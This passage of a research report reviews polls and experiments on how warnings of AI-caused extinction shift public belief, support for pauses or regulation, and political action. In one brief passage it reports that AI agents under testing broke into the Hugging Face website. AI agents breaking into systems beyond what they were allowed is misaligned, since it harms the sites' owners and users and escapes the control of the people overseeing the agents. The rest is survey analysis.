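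| *Time*, Barten and Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | about +4 | +1.3 |
| Fox News article on an AI "godfather" | about +4 | +0.9 |

Yudkowsky's article raised the average probability most, so the bluntest message did not provoke general disbelief, at least among these readers. It ranked behind CNN and *The Economist* on concern but ahead of the two Fox News items. The differences between items are hard to interpret with 50 people in each group. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about four points between two equally persuasive items.

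The Observatory thinks that trust in the outlet explains much of the variation. More than 80 percent of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, compared with 55 and 62 percent in the two Fox News groups. But the two *Time* articles ranked first and joint last in their effect on participants' probability estimates. That difference must come from the writers' arguments, who the writers were, or chance.

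The Existential Risk Observatory measured awareness separately. It asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, before and after seeing an item, and counted them as more aware if AI appeared only on the second list or ranked higher there. Between about 30 and 52 percent met this test, depending on the item. The question doesn't suggest an answer, but someone who lists AI five minutes after watching a video about it may only be remembering the video. Before seeing any of the items, 12.3 percent of these participants listed AI, up from 6.9 percent in a similar sample in December 2022, and a later Observatory post is titled *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. If the pattern at Harvard holds generally, each item should now have a smaller effect, because fewer people are hearing the argument for the first time.

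The same participants answered questions about a six-month pause in training systems more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports that the share who said laboratories should pause rose from 24 to 39 percent. The share who wanted the government to impose a moratorium if laboratories did not pause rose from 22 to 35 percent. Including those who said "maybe", support for a voluntary pause rose from 61 to 73 percent, so the share who said no fell by about a third.

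Fifteen points is a large shift for a single article or video, but support for the pause did not simply follow belief in extinction. Support afterwards was highest (54 percent for a voluntary pause) among those who had watched the CNN and CNBC items. Both items argued for pausing, and the CNBC item named the same measure the survey asked about. Yudkowsky's readers raised their estimate of the probability of extinction the most, but were less likely than those viewers to support the pause. He had called for something much more drastic than a six-month pause, and the Observatory did not ask about an indefinite stop.

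The Observatory also asked how likely people were to vote in a referendum on a temporary halt. The average rose by 1.5 points out of 10 in both the CNN group and the group that read Yudkowsky, but hardly rose in the Fox News groups. This measures interest in the question more than support for a halt, since an opponent could be just as likely to vote. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. One reader of the post pointed out that the site's users are well educated and lean towards the Democrats, and that the Observatory had not adjusted for this.

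A test of written arguments produced much smaller effects. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes four rounds of polling with about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause extinction or leave people "substantially disempowered", then read one of eleven short arguments and estimated it again. Because the question asks what would happen if such AI is developed, it is the closest of all these questions to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim.

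The arguments came from the group's list, AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. One of them, on "competent non-aligned agents", closely resembles the book's argument. In this argument, people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, and will fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare. The systems will be capable enough to gain power, so AIs will control the future. The list also gives counterarguments to each argument, such as that it is unclear whether AI will tend to have bad goals.

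In the first round, participants also saw the counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. This puzzled the researchers, because people often lowered their estimates while describing the argument as fairly compelling. The researchers then removed the counterarguments, and in the main round 20 percent of participants raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them and 65 percent left them unchanged. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 points.

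That rise is barely distinguishable from noise. The percentages correspond to roughly 100 people moving up and 75 moving down, and if each had been equally likely to go either way, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in fifteen. The researchers also included a control text that was only about AI's contribution to making music, but introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven texts, yet it was among the worst at raising their estimates of the risk. The real arguments therefore probably had some effect, but people's ratings of how persuasive a text is seem to be a poor guide to whether it persuades them.

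The way people entered their answers also affected the results. Those who used a slider raised and lowered their estimates more often, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People who chose from buttons gave much lower initial estimates, perhaps because options such as "under 1 percent" made small numbers seem acceptable. Before reading anything, participants' average estimate was 24 percent and the median was 11 percent. A minority with very high answers pulled up the average, so a campaigner who quoted it would make the public sound more worried than the typical respondent.

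Each argument had about 45 readers, so the ranking is rough, but it doesn't favour the narrative. The most effective arguments described ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people using AI to make catastrophic tools. Arguments about AI systems as hostile or indifferent agents ranked lower. The least effective was the appeal to expert opinion, which told readers that experts give extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%". One commenter suggested that readers with higher estimates had lowered them towards this figure. Citing expert surveys could therefore be a mistake when the audience is already more worried than the experts.

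The reversal in the first round may have happened because AI Impacts gave its readers counterarguments with no reply. At the Harvard event, Soares could answer each objection, and attendees raised their estimates of the risk. This explanation is only a hypothesis, since the first round involved just 40 people and the comparison between rounds was not randomised. If it is right, a fair debate need not weaken the warning, but someone who reads the argument alongside a list of objections may come away less worried.

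### Experiments with a comparison group

Everyone in the studies so far answered the same questions twice, and may have guessed what result the researchers hoped for. Survey experiments largely avoid this problem, but few have used warnings of extinction.

In an early experiment, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), a representative sample of Americans answered questions about AI, some after reading a single sentence. One version described social progress, and another raised the possibility that AI "could spell the end of humanity", along with other dangers. Support for developing AI was 59 percent after the hopeful sentence, 55 percent after the frightening one and 58 percent with neither. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

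Longer texts have had more effect. In a May 2024 experiment, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, researchers gave a national panel of Americans a definition of AI, then gave two randomly chosen groups a mock news article of just over 400 words. One article listed AI's benefits for jobs, health care, public safety and education. The other covered the same subjects but stressed risks such as mistakes, surveillance and pupils who never learn to write.

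The negative article lowered readers' ratings of AI's likely impact on everyday life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, compared with a control group. This was about twice the effect of the positive article, which raised them by 0.40 points. The negative article also reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points and slightly reduced trust in science. It raised the importance people attached to federal regulation by less (0.21 points), which suggests that people who turn against a technology do not come to favor regulating it to the same extent.

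Both articles were about everyday risks, so the result shows only that bad news easily shifts opinion on AI. The researchers also excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on their article. They could not apply this filter to the control group, which had no article to read, so the groups may have differed in attentiveness. The effects of reading may look larger than they would among people who skim.

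Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, cited that experiment as a reason to expect that risk-focused texts would change people's minds. They mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms, as thinking or deciding, affects readers' views, and found that it made little difference. To check that a single sitting could change opinions at all, they also gave one group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. They recruited Americans through Prolific between January and May 2026, and 97 people read the packet and passed a comprehension test.

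These readers came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith that safety testing works. Hou and colleagues calculated that the data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions about the effect on society had changed than if they had not. For safety testing, this ratio, called a Bayes factor, was 37. A large Bayes factor is strong evidence that opinions changed, but the change can be modest.

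The answers on whether humans might lose control of AI, the narrative's central claim, were inconclusive. This may be partly because Hou and colleagues used different statements before and after the reading, which can itself change the answers. They did not ask readers to estimate the probability of extinction. MIRI would welcome the loss of faith in testing, because it thinks that partial measures cannot make superintelligence safe. In Witte's model, however, that loss also removes a remedy that people might have found achievable, and the packet's readers would then need to believe in a larger one.

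The best controlled evidence on extinction warnings comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments on Prolific in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 3,000 people split between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions on one of three topics, which were AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its present harms and its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would not differ between groups.

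The existential headlines alone made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, about as much as if one reader in four had moved up a point. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, they rose by 0.31, which is proportionally smaller and was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

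Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm, which combines whether AI could cause the harm with whether it will. They noticed this problem, and in later experiments they asked separately about capability, likelihood over the next ten years and how serious the impact would be.

### Whether saying "soon" helps

Campaigners often stress that time is short. People may see a distant danger as someone else's problem, so a nearer date should make them feel more at risk. Witte's model also suggests this.

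According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults either to a control group or to read a forecast of job losses from "transformative AI" in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Taken together, the forecasts made people more worried about unemployment caused by technology. The nearer dates generally did not worry people more than the distant one, and none of the forecasts changed support for limits on automation, retraining programmes or a universal basic income.

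*People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), UC Merced's account of the same experiment, adds that Menon and Zhang ran it in March 2024, when the 2026 forecast was less than three years away. Only the group given 2060 became significantly more worried about losing their jobs. The researchers suggest that this date may have seemed more believable. This does not establish that a distant date works better. With about 600 people per group, one result can reach statistical significance while two others fall just short, even if all three forecasts had the same effect.

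Their explanation is still plausible. A near date makes a warning more urgent but also harder to believe, and the two effects could cancel out. Warnings of extinction are probably harder to believe than warnings of unemployment, since people have seen jobs disappear before. But AI has advanced a great deal since early 2024, and a forecast that sounded absurd then might sound less so now. We can't be very confident that the result applies to the extinction-by-default narrative until someone repeats the experiment with extinction as the outcome.

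People became somewhat more worried about technological unemployment but wanted the same policies as before, even though retraining and a basic income are familiar and seem much easier to achieve than a worldwide halt. Stronger belief in a risk can therefore fail to increase support for a remedy, even an ordinary one.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and fake pornography, and that this suits technology companies. Others reply that people can worry about both. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes both positions and argues in its full title that the distraction has probably not happened.

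Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this. If the critics were right, people who had read the existential headlines should have been less concerned about present harms than people who had read nothing. The results varied:

| Effect of existential headlines on ratings of present harms | Earlier experiment | June 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February), reliable | +0.12, not reliable after correction |
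| How likely they are (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May), not reliable after correction | +0.07, no clear effect |
| How serious they would be (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May), borderline | +0.11, no clear effect |

The only result that supports the critics is a 0.42-point drop in how serious present harms seemed. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction (adjusted *p* = 0.051) and did not reappear in June, when more people took part. In the other results, the existential headlines tended to make people slightly more worried about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, a more cautious claim than their paper's title.

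Participants in the third experiment rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing present harms, whichever headlines they had read. A few headlines made catastrophe seem a little more possible, but participants still worried more about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. This may limit how much the narrative can achieve by changing beliefs.

Critics could still be right that extinction warnings distract institutions from other problems. Hoes and Gilardi had individuals rate each danger on its own scale, so a person could give both a 9 out of 10. Legislators and newspaper editors have limited time and space, and attention they give to extinction may leave less for other problems. An experiment on individual readers cannot detect this effect.

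## Support for a pause: what polls and experiments show

Since early 2023, pollsters have asked what governments should do about AI, and they have nearly always found majorities in favour of restraining it. But they have asked about four different demands, which headlines often mix up.

| Demand | What AI companies would have to do | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Follow rules, such as passing safety tests, while development continues | No end date |
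| Slowdown | Develop more capable systems less quickly | Usually unstated |
| Six-month pause | Stop training the most powerful systems | After six months |
| Indefinite stop | Stop developing the most powerful systems | Never, or when developers can show that it is safe to go on |

The extinction-by-default narrative supports only an indefinite stop, because if building superintelligence with present methods kills everyone, building it under licence or six months later would too. People who want an indefinite stop will usually also tell a pollster that AI is developing too fast, but many who say this want only better rules.

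### Autumn 2026: slower, but still moving

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, is the most helpful poll for telling these demands apart. Quinnipiac gave American adults four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. Thirty percent chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47 percent chose slowing down. The remaining 23 percent wanted the present pace or a faster one, or had no opinion. About three-quarters therefore wanted restraint, but most of them preferred a slowdown to a stop. Some of the 30 percent may have had only a short stop in mind, since evaluating a system could take a few months and the system might pass.

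In the same poll, 73 percent were very concerned (38 percent) or somewhat concerned (35 percent) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This concern may not mean wide acceptance of the narrative. When Quinnipiac asked which danger worried people more, 52 percent said people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent said AI agents acting on their own. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI will kill everyone whether or not anybody misuses it. Someone who mainly fears misuse has reason to want controls on who can use powerful systems, but those controls would not prevent the danger the book describes.

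The question about speed is vaguer. In a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research between 24 and 28 September, 64 percent of 2,140 adults said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About a quarter thought the pace was right and 8 percent thought it too slow. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal for the government. People can think AI is developing too fast for many reasons. In the Associated Press story about the poll, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times), a truck driver from Minnesota said his main concern was job losses, including his own.

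Two polls from mid-September seem to conflict on whether Americans want to stop AI development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concluded that Americans want to slow development "but not stop it", even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The polling firm Public First interviewed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 48 percent said that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted them to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits.

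The two results are compatible. The choice that Politico published had no option for a slowdown, so people who wanted one had to pick a pause of unstated length, pick continued development, or say they didn't know, as 22 percent of respondents did. The statement in favour of a pause also includes a reason that has little to do with extinction, so someone who is content with today's chatbots and sees no need for better ones could choose it.

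Politico's figures also show that most supporters of a pause did not think extinction almost certain. Seventeen percent of respondents thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Headlines added these together, as in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, but someone who sees a moderate risk may think it worth taking. Only the 17 percent hold a belief close to the narrative's, and even if all of them favoured the pause, they would make up about a third of its supporters. Since 48 percent wanted a pause and only 37 percent gave either of the two higher ratings, at least 11 percent of all respondents chose the pause while rating the risk as moderate or lower.

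Regulation is more popular than a slowdown or a pause. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. Gallup found a similar split, 80 to 9 percent, on whether the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Strict regulation has less support. In August 2026, 59 percent favoured it because of AI's risks and 25 percent favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

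The Egyptian news site El Balad reports that 69 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents also thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China on AI, although 81 percent put safety ahead of leading in innovation. Quinnipiac's question about pace covered only American companies, whereas those who warn of near-certain extinction want a worldwide halt. A respondent who fears China might reject an American halt but accept a worldwide one.

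Polls taken closer to the early November midterm elections focused more on everyday harms. iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* describes an October poll of more than 2,500 Americans for the *Washington Post*. About a third were strongly worried that AI could lead to human extinction, but more than six in ten saw a high or very high risk that it would destroy large numbers of jobs. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026), published on 6 November, cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 84 percent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers and majorities in both parties wanted stricter regulation.

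Opinion in other Western countries is similar. Public First also asked Politico's questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, support for the open-ended pause ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain. Loupia's (2026) *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* reports that 62 percent of people in France saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. According to the Ukrainian-language site IRTAFAX, an average of 12 percent across the six countries thought destruction almost certain. The American share was 17 percent, yet American support for a pause was in the middle of the range. Six countries make a weak test, but the results do not suggest that support for a pause is higher where more people think destruction almost certain.

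Some of this European support may be loosely held. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) draws on a nine-country survey in which 41 to 45 percent of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or undecided about AI's merits. Dessewffy concludes that people want rules but not bans.

### Break-ins and warnings came at the same time

It is hard to tell from these results whether the campaigners' message is working, because the public heard about much else in the months before the polls. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In September, the heads of leading AI companies began asking for a slower pace themselves. Blaze Media's *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) notes that Public First interviewed people while warnings from current and former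 employees of Anthropic, a leading AI company, were in the headlines. Someone who told Public First that AI might destroy humanity could have been persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares, by Anthropic's chief executive, by the break-in, or by a film.

The warnings from inside the industry may also have been more believable because the people giving them stood to lose money from a slowdown. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who said the technology could kill humanity meant it, and 26 percent thought they were marketing their products. Small campaign groups lack both this audience and this kind of credibility, so even if the industry warnings changed opinion, the same claim from MIRI might not have the same effect.

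It is also unclear how much opinion changed. In a Pew Research Center poll conducted between 17 and 23 February 2026, months before the break-ins, 63 percent of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). YouGov (2026) put the figure at 71 percent in May. AP-NORC's 64 percent in September is close to Pew's figure and below YouGov's. If anything, Pew's figure understates how common the view was in February relative to September, because 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while almost everyone in AP-NORC's poll gave an opinion. Among Pew's respondents who had an opinion, 75 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly.

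On the one question Quinnipiac repeated, 53 percent of people in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Demand for regulation also predated the summer. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in February and March that 65 percent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In a Fox News poll from May, 77 percent of voters called regulation extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Half a year earlier, eight in ten voters had preferred careful development to rapid advancement (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

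The gap between the parties does seem to have widened. At the end of May, YouGov found that 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76 and 54 percent, a gap of 22 points rather than 5. In Politico's poll, 58 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters supported an open-ended pause, compared with 44 percent of Donald Trump's. By then Trump had publicly opposed slowing down. Voters often take their views on unfamiliar issues from politicians they trust, which could explain a drop among Republicans. But different pollsters asked these questions, and part of the gap may come from their methods.

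None of the autumn polls compared people who had heard the narrative with similar people who had not, so none can isolate its effect.

### How much the question matters

Pollsters asked about a six-month pause in 2023, soon after the Future of Life Institute published its open letter. In YouGov's first poll, 69 percent of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. That question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, which may have encouraged people to agree. YouGov then tested three versions on separate groups later in April:

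- With no introduction, 58 percent supported the pause.
- With the sentence about the letter, 61 percent did.
- With that sentence and a short statement of the opposing view, 60 percent did.

Results for the three wordings differed by at most three points. The wording that scored 61 percent had scored 69 percent in the first poll, a larger difference than any between the wordings.

In the same month Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked a more neutral question, telling respondents only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed. Of 2,444 adults, weighted to resemble the American population, 51 percent supported the pause, 25 percent opposed it, 20 percent were neutral and 4 percent didn't know. Some of the drop from YouGov's figures comes from people who took the neutral option, but support was also a little lower among those who took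 a side, at 67 percent compared with 74 percent in YouGov's version with the opposing view.

A majority already favored some restraint on AI more than two years before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 people, 72 percent preferred slowing down AI development and 8 percent preferred speeding it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). A similar share, 77 percent, chose slowing down or stopping in Quinnipiac's poll three years later.

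Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement has varied more, even though its wording is always the same. It has ranged from about 40 percent among Harvard undergraduates to 93 percent among Soares's audience at Harvard. The gap comes mostly from who answered and what they had heard beforehand. People who don't agree with the statement might still accept the risk but rank it below pandemics and nuclear war.

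Questions about how likely extinction is are much more sensitive to wording. In April 2023, YouGov asked with no time limit, and 44 percent said it was very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. When Rethink Priorities asked about the next 50 years, 22 percent thought it at least moderately likely, and 9 percent did for the next 10 years. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters called extinction from AI likely in mid-2026. Its title refers to how few of them ranked AI among their most important issues. Depending on which earlier figure it is compared with, the 2026 result could suggest that fear had fallen or that it had tripled.

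How a pollster describes AI may matter too. In January 2023 Monmouth University described it as "computers that can think for themselves", and 9 percent of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, 48 percent did in a poll by Rethink Priorities. Rethink Priorities suggests that Monmouth's description made people imagine hostile machines, though its own poll also offered more answers to choose from.

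Support for a halt depends most on what other options people are offered. A survey of Americans by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt, helped to show this. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove that it is safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The survey ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Later that October, the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it.

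If everyone answered both questions, at least a third of Americans supported pausing advanced AI and also supported developing it slowly. Those answers conflict if people were describing a plan, but they make sense if people were approving of anything that sounded careful. Most respondents also expected developers to build superhuman AI anyway.

*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports an even larger majority in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in. In its survey, 1,007 likely voters had to agree or disagree with statements about controlling AI. Eighty-six percent wanted an off switch for the most powerful systems, and 84 percent wanted Congress to make sure that somebody deals with the risk of losing control. Eighty-two percent agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show they can control it. This last statement is close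 to MIRI's condition for ending a halt.

| Poll | What people could choose | Share choosing a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Stop until companies can evaluate safety, slow down, keep the same pace, or speed up | 30% |
| Politico, September 2026, in The Express Tribune | Pause because AI is good enough, or continue for the benefits | 48% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | An immediate pause until developers prove safety | Just under two-thirds |
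| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Agree or disagree: no smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | 82% |

The polls also differ in their dates, samples and definitions of AI, so the alternatives offered cannot explain the whole range from 30 to 82 percent. But the order is what one would expect. In Quinnipiac's poll, people picked the policy they liked best, and many who would have tolerated a stop preferred a slowdown. The AI Policy Institute's respondents only had to judge whether a cautious-sounding statement was acceptable, and survey researchers have long known that some people agree with almost any statement. Support for the three statements varied by no more than four points, even though requiring an off switch is a much smaller step than banning smarter-than-human AI, which suggests that many respondents were expressing a general wish for control.

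None of the questions mentioned what MIRI's proposal would involve, such as limits on computing power, an international agency and inspections of data centres. Legislators therefore can't use the answers to predict how a real treaty would fare once its opponents start describing these requirements. The 30 percent in Quinnipiac's poll is the better guide to how many people would choose a halt over milder measures, while the larger figures indicate how many might accept one.

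Campaigners sometimes worry that the word "ban" reduces support for their proposals. SafeToSay's *The other side tested their message*, a sales page for a service that rewrites messages about AI policy, cites research on more than 60,000 people for this claim. SafeToSay does not name the study or give its questions, so nobody can check the claim, and it deserves no weight until the original study is available. A study would also need to separate the effect of the word from that of the policy, because people who prefer "standards" to a "ban" may be rejecting the stricter policy rather than the word.

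### Fearful and hopeful articles

Experiments can separate the effect of a warning from the effect of the news. Johanna Roniger ran one with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fearful article covered only the risks. The hopeful article stressed promising efforts to reduce the risks, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope. Readers reported the emotions they felt, then answered questions about the risk and about policy. Roniger copied the policy questions from Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll, including its neutral introduction to the six-month pause.

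| What Roniger measured | Effect of the articles | What seemed to drive it |
|---|---|---|
| How high people rated the risk of extinction (1 to 7) | The fearful article raised it most, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one | Fear raised it; doubts about the fearful article's credibility held it back |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | All three raised it; the hopeful article scored highest, but the differences between articles were not significant | Belief that regulation would work, and credibility; fear also helped |
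| Support for a six-month pause | The fearful article raised it most | Fear raised it; hope lowered it |
| Plans to read or talk about the risks in the next six months | The fearful and hopeful articles raised them slightly | Fear and hope both raised them |

The fearful article cut the share of people who rated the risk of extinction as extremely low to a third of its level in the control group, and raised the share who rated it extremely high from 2 to 9 percent. If the four groups were the same size, the second change was from about 6 people to about 27.

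Readers also found the fearful article less credible. Fear raised their estimate of the danger and some readers' doubts lowered it, but the net effect in this experiment was an increase. In Roniger's article, a catastrophe caused by future systems was only a possibility, whereas in the extinction-by-default narrative it is almost certain. That stronger claim could be less credible without being much more frightening, in which case it might lower readers' estimate of the danger overall.

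The results for regulation fit the research on fear appeals, which has found that a warning persuades more when people believe in the remedy. A federal agency helps only if it is competent and companies obey it. Readers of the hopeful article, which described promising work on safety, were more confident that regulation would be effective, and that confidence made up for their weaker sense of danger.

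A six-month pause, by contrast, is easy to picture, and people can believe it would delay the danger without trusting an agency's judgement. Their support then depends mainly on how alarmed they are, which would explain why fear affected it most. Hope reduces support, because people who think researchers are already dealing with the risks have less reason to interrupt them. Similarly, in Rethink Priorities' poll, people who expected AI to cause extinction within 50 years were more likely to support the pause, but the link between that belief and support for regulation was not robust.

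Part of the contrast may be due to what Roniger measured. She describes a measure of how effective people thought regulation would be, but mentions no equivalent for the pause. If she did not ask whether a pause would work, her analysis could not have found that this belief mattered. Her analysis of emotions is also limited, because she could randomly assign the articles people read but not the emotions they felt. People who reported fear may already have been inclined to worry about AI and to favour a pause. The evidence that the fearful article raised support for a pause is therefore stronger than the evidence that fear was the reason.

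Roniger asks readers to interpret her results with caution. The study was her first of this kind, and she had one summer to write the dissertation. She says she tested too many things without robust hypotheses, had trouble choosing the right statistical analysis, and would have liked more time to discuss the results. When a study tests many outcomes, some will look significant by chance. The dissertation was unpublished when she described it.

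Otto, of the Existential Risk Observatory, raised another problem in a reply to Roniger's summary. The study used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles, such as the examples or the quality of the writing, could have produced the results. Researchers usually address this by writing several articles in each tone. The groups were also too small to detect modest differences. With 300 people in each, and answers on a seven-point scale that typically vary by 1.7 points, the margin of error on the gap between two groups is about 0.27 points. The hopeful article could therefore have been somewhat better than the fearful one at winning support for regulation, or no better at all.

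Even so, her main result agrees with the Observatory's earlier study, in which news items also raised support for a six-month pause. The two studies make it fairly likely that a frightening account of AI can, at least for a few minutes, raise support for a short pause.

Fear may not have the same effect on support for an indefinite stop. A lasting worldwide halt is more like regulation than like a six-month break, because it works only if governments enforce it. Support for it may therefore depend on whether people think it could work. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same frightening article and varying only the remedy they are asked about, such as an agency, a six-month pause or a permanent treaty.

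## Attention and action: whether concern turns into political demand

Most Americans tell pollsters that they want AI development to slow down or stop, yet few press politicians for this. Polls record which option people prefer, but usually not how much they care. Someone can say that AI is moving too fast, think no more about it and vote based on food prices. Few voters in Jain's mid-2026 poll, for example, ranked AI among their most important issues. Sam Nadel, who directs Social Change Lab, a British organisation that researches social movements, calls this difference between opinion and action a "mobilization gap" in *How to mobilize people on AI risk* (2025).

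### Why majorities can stay quiet

Few people contact politicians about anything. IDEA (2025), a democracy institute at Ohio State University, found that 21.7 percent of Americans said they had contacted or tried to contact a member of Congress in the past year. Other estimates range from 8 to 15 percent. IDEA's figure is generous, since nearly a third of the people it counted listed answering an online poll or survey as one of the ways they had expressed their views.

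Nearly half the adults in a congressional district could want a pause on AI without their representative being able to tell from the mail. As a rough calculation, if a district has 600,000 adults and 48 percent favour a pause of unstated length, as in Politico's September 2026 poll, that makes 288,000 people. If one in ten of them contacts Congress during the year, on any subject, 28,800 do so. If one in fifty of those writes about AI (an invented share), the representative receives 576 messages about it a year, or about eleven a week.

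In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025) name two obstacles that keep people who accept a danger from acting on it. People see the threat as distant or irrelevant to them, or they think their own actions make no difference. The researchers tested 17 ways to overcome these obstacles on 7,624 people. Those that stressed the subject's importance to other people in one's life did most to get participants to share news articles. Both obstacles apply to AI extinction, since it has not harmed anyone yet and the remedy is a worldwide treaty, which one person can do little to bring about.

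Greater salience doesn't guarantee action either. *Disruptive environmental activism* describes a British randomised trial in which some people read an article about disruptive climate protests. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports that the article made readers more likely to name the environment among the country's top problems but had no measurable effect on what they intended to do.

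### The Seismic Foundation's message test

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which dangers of AI would move people to act. According to the paper's summary page, they wrote it for the Centre for Future Generations (a European think tank), Blue State (a campaign agency) and the Seismic Foundation. The Seismic Foundation is a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

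On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans messages on six themes, with three messages per theme: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They used the MaxDiff method, in which each respondent picks the most and least motivating of four messages on each of 15 screens. That produces a lot of data:

1,063 people × 15 screens × 4 messages = 63,780 showings

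63,780 showings ÷ 18 messages ≈ 3,543 showings per message

On average, then, each respondent saw each message a little more than three times, alongside different rivals. The simplest way to turn the choices into a score is:

score = (times chosen as most − times chosen as least) ÷ times shown

In an invented example, a message that respondents chose as most motivating 1,200 times and as least motivating 600 times would score (1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,543, or +0.17. With the counts reversed, it would score −0.17. People who chose at random would pick each message about 886 times as most motivating and equally often as least motivating, for a score of zero. Trippenbach and colleagues also interpret zero as the score expected from random choice.

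Jobs had the highest average score, and the three messages about children also did well. Those three had similar scores, which suggests that the subject appealed to people regardless of wording. Weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. Respondents tended to pick messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as least motivating, and existential risk had the lowest average score.

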